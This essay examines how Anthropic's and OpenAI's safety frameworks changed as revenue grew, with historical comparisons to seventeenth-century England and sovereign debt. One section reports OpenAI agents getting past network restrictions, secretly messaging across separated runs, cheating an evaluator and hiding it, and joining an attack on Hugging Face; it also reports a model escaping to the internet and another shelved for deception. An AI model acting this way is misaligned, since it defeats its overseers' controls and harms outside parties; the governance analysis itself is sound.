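A company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, however much harm it causes, so outsiders depend partly on rules that its leaders set for themselves. AI developers publish such rules as safety frameworks, which list the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Leaders wrote the first frameworks when a pause would have cost them little, and now apply them when billions of dollars depend on the next model. Revisions to the frameworks are therefore useful evidence of how growth affects accountability.

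Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their safety frameworks as their revenue grew. On the whole, they have promised to explain more and given themselves more freedom to go ahead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place before going further. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote in the original text that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

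Anthropic's safety policy included an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how it widened. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the policy was binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

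Anthropic also relaxed some of its rules after finding them awkward. It had promised to repeat its evaluations every three months, and it admits that it once finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter deadline led to rushed tests. That may well be right, but Anthropic did not need outside approval for the change.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company takes some precautions regardless of what its rivals do, and only recommends stronger ones for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection against theft of its models by hostile states to the recommendations, but kept all its existing safeguards.

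The company still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

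Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that better models were available before the studies ended. Governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards that the policy would require next. Above all, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

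Revenue is not among these reasons, but Anthropic said it had met its existing standard at reasonable cost and doubted it could do so at higher levels. So it kept the rule while compliance was affordable and changed it before the more expensive requirements applied. This fits the reputation model, in which a company's gain from breaking a promise can grow with its sales. Judging by its later figures, Anthropic took in about as much in the quarter when it dropped the pause as in all of 2025. But the timing fits Anthropic's own explanation equally well, because a poorer company would have found the higher safeguards even harder to build.

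Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger costly safeguards. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting such risks would alarm the public less than a pause would. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

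### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining its reasons for going ahead despite the risks it found. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are not binding.

One addition to the policy binds Anthropic's leaders. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The trust can therefore block a decision about a model directly, rather than through the directors it elects. However, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

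In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. About two weeks earlier, directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board, but it is unclear whether this influenced the decision.

Growth had a more direct effect in July. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it now guarantees this for only 200 employees, which could be less than 4% of its workforce. The rest see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cites its growth as one reason for sharing sensitive material with fewer people. The change makes sense, because secrets are harder to keep in a company of 5,000 than in one of 500, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that a published report was misleading.

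### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, it decided it could release "high"-risk models with suitable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Part of the difference is that the new levels measure what a model can do, and a dangerous ability may be acceptable if the safeguards around it work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's forum post, calls the new structure more sensible but points out that OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work.

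OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but otherwise executives decide whether to release their own company's models.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not raise the overall level of risk. But once a dangerous model is on the market, a developer can nearly always argue that a second one adds little risk. If several developers have such exceptions, the least careful of them can lead the others to lower their standards.

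OpenAI published a separate framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its main policy. Promises that go beyond the law are therefore presumably still voluntary, even though California can penalise a developer for breaking its official framework.

| Date | Change | Effect on leaders |
|---|---|---|
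| September 2023 | Anthropic implies it will pause if safeguards fall behind | Bound them more |
| December 2023 | OpenAI rules out releasing models above "medium" risk | Bound them more |
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests less often and widens its exception for careless rivals | Bound them less |
| October 2024 | Anthropic sets up anonymous reporting of breaches and protects staff who report them | Bound them more |
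| March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Bound them less |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows "high"-risk releases with safeguards and adds its rivals clause | Bound them less |
| April 2025 | OpenAI promises reports on its safeguards | Disclosed more |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its current safeguards to stop theft by sophisticated insiders | Bound them less |
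| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the pause | Bound them less |
| February 2026 | Anthropic introduces Risk Reports and public safety goals | Disclosed more |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's board and trust must approve arguments based on rivals' risks | Bound them more |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can demand outside reviews and approves reviewers | Bound them more |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework for Californian and European law | Disclosed more |
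| July 2026 | Anthropic guarantees unredacted reports to fewer staff | Disclosed less internally |

Both companies weakened their promises about what they would not build or release. Anthropic strengthened its promises about who must see or approve a decision, and these are closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. But a board that must approve a risky model has less basis for holding executives to account if the company has dropped the rule against releasing it.

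### What outside scores can show

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

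The median governance score was 20%, although a company combining the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap is the largest because developers can copy governance practices from older industries, whereas they still have to invent ways of measuring some AI risks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion and Microsoft, which has far more revenue, scored 25%, so revenue alone evidently does not lead a company to appoint such an executive.

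These scores measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

Two older projects allow a comparison over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched in 2023, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices.

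| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $41 million | $386 million | $4.59 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | – | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Transparency index, average of all developers | 37 | 58 | about 40 |
| AI Safety Index, Anthropic (December) | – | C | C+ |
| AI Safety Index, OpenAI (December) | – | D+ | C+ |

This table supports conflicting interpretations. Transparency scores rose and then fell while revenue kept rising, and safety grades improved. Much of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the Stanford team rewrote many of its indicators for 2025 and added new companies. The Future of Life Institute also changed its indicators between editions.

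Even with consistent scores, the effect of revenue would be hard to isolate. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they copy one another's frameworks. Their models became more dangerous while their sales grew, which gave them a separate reason to be careful. New laws in California and Europe also required them to publish more. Anthropic replaced its policy less than two months after California's law took effect. A fair test would need a leading developer whose revenue stayed flat while everything else changed, and almost none exist.

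### OpenAI's response to the July attack

OpenAI's rules faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising the findings of a UN scientific panel, report that the agents got past network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but they built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. No person directed the individual steps of the attack on Hugging Face, which METR later found about 700 agents had joined.

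OpenAI then slowed some of its own work, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false.

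One written rule seems to have influenced how OpenAI handled a forthcoming model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. Its framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release, and OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. The attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI good reason to do this, so the rule may be only part of the explanation.

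These measures were expensive, so they were probably not only for show. But they did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were reaching the framework's highest thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy as its models neared the levels where the strictest rules would apply. No new version of OpenAI's framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's precautions became stricter in the meantime, but it chose most of them itself, and outsiders cannot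 easily hold a company to a framework that it is replacing.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model worked more persistently than its predecessor but was more deceptive and did worse on tests of whether it followed people's intentions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

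The timing of the decision was commercially awkward. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and Anthropic had overtaken it in second-quarter revenue, with $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion, according to Boursorama's *OpenAI renonce à un nouveau modèle d'IA* (2026). Still, OpenAI launched other models at the conference, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November. A model that misleads its users is also a worse product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason for the decision as well as a safety reason.

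It is less clear whether anyone made OpenAI's leaders delay the release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that researchers raised, so staff appear to have had some influence. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that the Foundation's committee may oversee them. Neither statement establishes that the committee ordered the delay. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop a release, but weak evidence that its board can force it to do so.

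### Proposals to slow the whole industry

Rival leaders broadly supported the slowdown that Dario Amodei called for in September 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Sam Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Amodei acknowledged that democratic countries would want to keep a lead over China, and he thought a strong global agreement was unlikely.

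Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under this proposal, developers would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

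Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. This shift would be unfortunate because OpenAI had just had to pause reinforcement learning for safety reasons.

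An agreed limit would answer the main argument for dropping unilateral promises, which is that they only make careful developers fall behind careless ones. For the limit to make leaders accountable, somebody would also have to check the figures and be able to penalise a developer that exceeded it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Altman matched Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access, but Anthropic has come closer to keeping it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly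 object to a redaction.

Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs permission to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

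OpenAI started by giving outside researchers short visits. Two METR staff and another outside researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack but had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. In a separate pilot that ended in August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. The two researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave the company a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not disclose what it had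 removed.

The assessments that OpenAI announced in November are longer and more open, but they still fall short of Altman's pledge. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
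- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that are only in internal use.
- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

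None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that he had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for access Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

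METR's position at Anthropic barely meets Bovens's definition of accountability. METR can question the company and publish its judgement, and bad publicity counts as a consequence. It is also well informed, because it can see evidence before a release rather than after an accident. But it is less independent than it looks, since Anthropic chose it and can presumably end the arrangement, and it has no power to block the company's decisions. OpenAI's arrangements are closer to commissioned research, except that Apollo can publish findings the company dislikes.

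Outside evaluators have more influence if they report to someone inside the company who can act on their findings. Anthropic's trust could use an outside review to decide whether to approve a Risk Report or replace a director, instead of relying on staff whose bosses it was judging. On 29 September, leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that could create a similar arrangement at other companies. They promised to hire independent external auditors and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' findings, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Directors would then hear about problems from outside auditors as well as executives.

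## How accepting limits can help a developer grow

Executives who agree to outside auditors or release limits usually present them as a sacrifice for safety. Some political economists think such limits can also bring gains that make up for the sacrifice, because people are more willing to lend to, work for or buy from someone who cannot easily break a promise. Their best-known example is seventeenth-century England, where the Crown (the monarch and the monarch's ministers) borrowed far more once Parliament could stop it from cheating its lenders.

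### Why a weaker king could borrow more

The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the 17th century, were bad debtors. In 1617 James I borrowed just under £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then made the lenders renew the loan year after year without interest. The Crown did not repay them until 1628.

North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the wish to borrow again did not make kings more honest because wars kept putting the throne at risk. A king who might not survive the year cared little about his credit in the next decade, so lenders needed something besides his reputation to rely on. The reputation model fails for a developer in a race for much the same reason.

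They got it after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when James II's opponents drove him out and Parliament gave the throne to William III and Mary II. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament audited the Crown's spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament also set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan.

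In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan formed the Bank of England, which then handled the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the Crown would have lost its main source of new money.

The people who gained this veto were largely those with money to lend, because Parliament represented the wealthy. William accepted the arrangement partly because Parliament had shown it could replace a king. He also gained from it, since Parliament agreed to approve enough taxes for his war against France. North and Weingast call such a bargain self-enforcing, meaning each side does better by keeping it than breaking it.

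A limit that offers the ruler nothing tends not to last. *Do Not Confuse Appearance and Function*, economist Vincent Geloso's essay in Cato Unbound, gives the example of Magna Carta. The 1215 version gave King John little reason to respect it, and he repudiated it. The 1225 version, which dropped many of the terms most hostile to the Crown, lasted.

Simple arithmetic shows what a believable promise is worth. Suppose a lender wants to earn 4%, about what the Dutch paid on long-term loans at the time, and thinks there is a probability q that the king will repay nothing. The lender needs an interest rate i at which

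(1 − q)(1 + i) = 1.04, so i = 1.04 / (1 − q) − 1

The lender charges 13.0% interest if q is 8%, but only 6.1% if q falls to 2%. A tax that raises £1 million a year would cover the interest on about £7.7 million of debt at the higher rate and £16.3 million at the lower one. The king can therefore borrow more than twice as much against the same tax when lenders trust him to repay.

The figures that North and Weingast collected follow this pattern:

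| Year | Government debt | Interest on government loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | About £1 million | 6% to 30%, short-term loans only |
| 1693 | – | 14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–1721 | £54 million | 5% |
| 1730–1731 | £51.4 million | 3% |

The rates after 1688 are for selected long-term loans, and another loan in 1698 still carried 8% interest. The growth in debt is more striking, from between 2% and 3% of national output to about 40% in nine years. North and Weingast say this borrowing played a critical part in England's success against France.

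The last row of the table also shows a weakness in the argument. In the example, even a king who was certain to repay would have to offer 4%. If the English government could borrow at 3%, interest rates must have fallen for everyone, and Parliament does not explain that fall.

### What historians dispute

In 1996, the economic historian Gregory Clark found no sign that private investors accepted lower returns after 1688, as they should have if the revolution had made property safer in general. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) reports that returns on English farmland stayed stable through the Civil War and the revolution, while rents in the Dutch province of Zealand moved with its wars. Clark concluded that private property had been secure in England since at least 1600.

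The government's own borrowing costs also look less impressive over a longer period. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that these costs stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. British rates rose and fell with Dutch ones, and Britain paid no less to borrow than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward reform in the short run.

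London's interest rates had also been falling before Parliament won. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman, 2022) uses the account books of the Corporation of London, the city's government, to trace what it paid its lenders. Rates fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century and briefly reached 4% in 1680, level with Amsterdam. Three years later the Corporation stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt. Lenders had evidently trusted it too much, so a low interest rate does not prove that a borrower's promise is sound.

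The most useful reply to these critics is *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012), which gives more weight to how much the government could borrow than to the interest rate it paid. Raising the rate for a borrower who may not repay is dangerous, because owing more makes default more tempting. If each extra percentage point of interest also made default one point more likely, the lender in the example would be worse off charging more. Such a lender does better to offer a smaller, shorter loan, or none at all.

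England's debt fits this account. The Crown had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but it had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. Critics had also mixed long-term and short-term interest rates. Taken separately, the long-term rate fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699, while the short-term rate fell only from about 10% to between 7% and 9%.

Cox also offers a different explanation, in which Parliament's most important new power was to grant taxes for short periods. After discounting for the delay, the taxes that Parliament could let lapse were worth about 7% of the Crown's yearly income under James II and about 69% under William and Mary. A king who would soon need another grant had to spend the last one as agreed. Parliament could also refuse new loans, so he could not borrow instead. This explanation does not require private property to have become safer, so Clark's evidence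 on land does not count against it.

Other historians doubt that formal rules were responsible for the change. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but note that Parliament had audited royal spending before and that a law calling for yearly parliaments dated from the fourteenth century. The change was in Parliament's ability to enforce such rules. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, puts more weight on the wars that followed, which forced the government to reform its finances.

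There is strong evidence that England's government could borrow much more, and for longer, soon after Parliament took control of its finances. The evidence that these limits made credit cheap within a generation is weak, and the evidence that they made the whole economy safer for investors is weaker still. An AI developer hoping for a similar reward should therefore expect to see it first in how much money it can raise. A reward that took forty years would come too late for leaders who think the decisive period will be over in five.

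### Hall's proposal for AI companies

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, applied this history to AI developers in January 2026, in response to Anthropic's new constitution for Claude. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Hall (2026) praises the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it whenever it likes.

Hall takes three requirements from political history:

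- **Divided power.** The Greek historian Polybius thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could each block the others.
- **Limits that enforce themselves.** The example is England after 1688, where breaking the bargain would have cost the king more than keeping it.
- **Institutions that outlast leaders.** Frederick the Great of Prussia governed tolerantly by the standards of his time, but nothing bound his successors to do the same.

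As a first step, Hall proposes that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven people whose only task is to prevent an AI dictatorship. That could mean a company too powerful to regulate, a government that uses AI to make opposition impossible, or an AI system that people can no longer stop. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, release decisions and internal discussions. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. If Anthropic would not grant it the power to delay releases, the board could at least warn the public.

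This board would have good access to information, and the petition would give staff a formal power they now lack. The board's independence would depend on who appointed and paid its members. Hall doesn't specify this, saying only that Anthropic must not be able to dismiss its enforcer or rewrite the contract alone. The power to delay a release is also significant, because major models come out about 110 days apart and a 90-day delay could erase most of a developer's lead over the next competitor.

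Hall offers several answers to the objection that a careful company would fall behind. Anthropic could promise to accept outside review with the power to halt a release once OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same, as countries do in arms control. The first company to accept real oversight might also embarrass the others into following. Limits might also help the company that accepts them. England outcompeted its rivals after the revolution of 1688 limited the Crown's power, and Hall suggests that a developer with enforceable commitments may attract the best researchers and earn the most trust.

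That last claim is a conjecture, and Hall presents it as one. The essay gives no figures on hiring, sales or investment. Hall also advises Meta, which competes with Anthropic, although Hall addresses the proposal to the whole industry.

Some of what Hall wanted has since happened in a weaker form, through the trust's board majority and METR's access to Anthropic. But the founders' controlling share makes the company depend more on the good intentions of particular people.

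### Whose money the limits protect

The English bargain worked because the limits protected the people who supplied the money. A lender who feared default could rely on a Parliament full of people with similar interests. But a limit on releasing dangerous models mainly protects people who have put no money into the company, and it may cost investors money.

This difference matters in the history of public debt. Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, compared 31 European states and cities between 1250 and 1750. Self-governing cities borrowed at rates about two percentage points lower than larger states did. Most of these cities had strong councils, but a strong council alone was not enough to secure low rates. Cities paid about 4.7 percentage points less when merchants, who owned much of the debt, held more than half the council seats.

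Merchants sometimes lost control, and creditors then had reason to worry. After a popular revolt in Genoa in 1339, one of the new government's first acts was to burn the list of the city's creditors. In 1576, the French king asked the national assembly for new taxes to keep paying his creditors, most of whom lived in Paris. The provincial majority refused because they saw no reason to send their money to Parisians. This check by a representative assembly made the king's debts less safe.

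These comparisons do not fully establish cause and effect, because a sudden economic crisis could have both weakened the merchants and raised interest rates. Stasavage found a similar result after accounting for changes in city population, which makes a crisis a less likely explanation. If the result is right, investors reward limits that put people like themselves in charge, not accountable government in general. A trust that answers to humanity might therefore worry them as much as the provincial deputies worried Paris.

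Safety limits can still be worth paying for. Suppose a limit lowers the chance that an accident destroys the company from q to q′, while the delays it causes cost a fraction c of the company's value. Investors who care only about money gain from the limit if

(1 − q′)(1 − c) > 1 − q

If the limit reduces the chance of ruin from 5% to 1%, investors should accept it as long as it costs less than about 4% of the company's value. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, that is roughly $57 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of testing. But if the accident would kill strangers without ruining the company, the limit does not change the chance of ruin, and investors lose money if it costs anything.

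The interests of investors and outsiders align most closely when an accident would ruin the company too, through lawsuits, a government order to shut down or the loss of its customers. Laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause would widen this overlap. Limits that help detect several problems at once would also widen it. For example, an auditor who can inspect a company's computer systems might find both a model that breaks its restrictions and a security flaw that could expose customers' data.

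The kind of investor a developer relies on also matters. The Crown's creditors were lenders, who could never earn more than the agreed interest, while AI developers have raised much of their money by selling shares. If a risky release has a 90% chance of doubling a company's value and a 10% chance of destroying it, shareholders gain 80% on average. A lender whom the company would otherwise have repaid in full gains nothing from the doubling and takes on a 10% chance of losing everything. Lenders therefore have more reason than shareholders to want a cautious developer, which strengthens the Harvard chapter's case for financing AI companies with debt.

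### What investors have paid for

Investors have funded developers with very different limits. OpenAI's investors asked for fewer limits in 2024. Investors bought SpaceX shares in June 2026 even though only Elon Musk can remove himself. Five months later, Anthropic went public with a trust that can elect most of its directors. Anthropic's target valuation was far higher than in its last private round, and by early December its shares had risen well above the listing price.

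Anthropic's listing is good evidence that a mission guardian does not deter investors, at least when the company is growing this fast, but it does not show that they paid extra for one. The same investors also accepted the founders' controlling share, which limits what shareholders can do and leaves the founders freer.

Comparing the valuations of SpaceX and Anthropic does not show whether investors pay more for a company with more limits, as Anthropic has. SpaceX's offering valued it at about 95 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic's target valuation was about 305 times its 2025 revenue, but its sales had grown so quickly that the target was only about 21 times its annualized sales for the third quarter of 2026. The choice of revenue figure changes the comparison far more than any plausible value of a trust could. SpaceX also builds rockets and sells satellite internet, which makes the two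 companies harder to compare.

Changes within Anthropic are no easier to interpret. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause, and in April the trust's directors became a majority of the board. Investors who valued Anthropic more highly that autumn may have liked either change, both or neither, and most were probably thinking about revenue.

The rules that most resemble Parliament's are the audit and prospectus rules that come with a stock listing. They protect investors, and companies accept them because a listing gives them access to many more buyers for their shares. These rules quite likely helped Anthropic raise money, but they would have helped just as much if it had no safety policy.

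Anthropic's investors also have nothing like the tight control over funding that Cox describes. William III had to return to Parliament for money every few months or years, whereas Anthropic had large cash reserves even before its listing. Until it needs to raise more, its customers can cut off its money faster than its investors can.

### Whether limits attract staff and customers

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic suggests that some researchers prefer a developer that accepts limits. The field is small, so even a few such moves could affect which company builds the better model.

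The broader hiring and retention figures are weak evidence of why people join or stay. Anthropic hired most of its staff while it was loosening several of its safety rules, and OpenAI was growing fast too. Both companies offered shares that were rising quickly in value, which is enough to explain much of the hiring, whether or not a trust or safety committee also attracted people. Retention is just as hard to interpret, because staff who are waiting for shares to vest have a reason to stay at either company.

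There is also substantial evidence against the idea that limits attract talent. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, using a power that the company had advertised as a safeguard, the staff rebelled. They may have objected to how the board used its power rather than to the power itself. Still, people who admire a limit when they join a company can come to resent it when it threatens their shares or their work. Staff may prefer Hall's idea of a promise that takes effect only if competitors match it, judging by their support for the July 2026 statement on pacing the whole industry.

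The evidence from customers is equally mixed. Anthropic's revenue surged in the spring of 2026, just after it had dropped one limit, the promise to pause, and kept two others in its dispute with the Pentagon. People can cite the Pentagon dispute as evidence that customers reward firm limits, or the dropped promise as evidence that they reward speed. But they can't separate the effects of those events from each other, or from the effect of Claude's improvement over the same months.

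Better evidence would come from cases where little else changed. A survey of researchers with similar offers from two developers could show why they chose one, and whether they would have taken less pay to join a developer with an external board that has real powers. Large customers could disclose whether their contracts depend on a supplier's safety rules. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can also measure how the share price moves in the hours after the company tightens or loosens a limit.

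A rise in the share price after a new limit would support Hall's claim that accountability can pay. A fall would be harder to judge, because it could mean either that the limit was wasteful or that it protected outsiders at investors' expense, as safety limits sometimes must.

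## What the history of states and firms does and does not show

England's kings gave Parliament control over public money because they needed its help to pay for wars. Political scientists have used cases like this to explain when a growing state has to answer to more people and when it can ignore them. Sociologists have asked similar questions about political parties, public agencies and charities. These theories draw on far more cases than the few AI developers can provide, but they help explain AI developers only if those developers are similar enough to the states and organizations studied.

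### A say for people who can leave

In revenue bargaining, rulers who depend on others for money give them a say in return. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modelled this bargaining with the rise of Europe's parliaments in mind. In their model, a government that wants to tax people may adopt policies they like so that they pay more willingly, and people who can easily move their wealth elsewhere get the best terms.

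In simplified form, suppose a ruler raises T a year from a group and would lose a fraction m of it by ignoring the group's wishes. If a concession costs the ruler C, making it pays when

m × T > C

If merchants and landowners each pay £1 million a year, but merchants could move 60% of their wealth abroad and landowners only 5%, the ruler would make a concession costing £200,000 to keep the merchants but not to keep the landowners. Peasants who pay little and cannot leave would get nothing. Bates and Lien therefore think the model explains democracy's limits as well as its origins.

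AI developers depend on researchers and computing suppliers as well as on money. This dependence allowed OpenAI's staff and Microsoft to press the board into reinstating Sam Altman in 2023, though neither had a vote. Growth changes who has this kind of power. As Anthropic gained customers, each one had less influence over the company, but a supplier of scarce chips can have as much as before.

The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can leave easily may do so without trying to change anything. A bank that moves its business from Claude to ChatGPT does not gain a seat on either company's board. Leaders may also respond to the threat of departure by lowering prices or improving the product, neither of which makes them more accountable.

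### What wars cost

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares rulers to racketeers who sell protection against dangers they partly create. Kings fought to hold off rivals and had to tax and borrow to pay for it. When their subjects resisted strongly enough, kings conceded legal rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies, an outcome nobody had planned.

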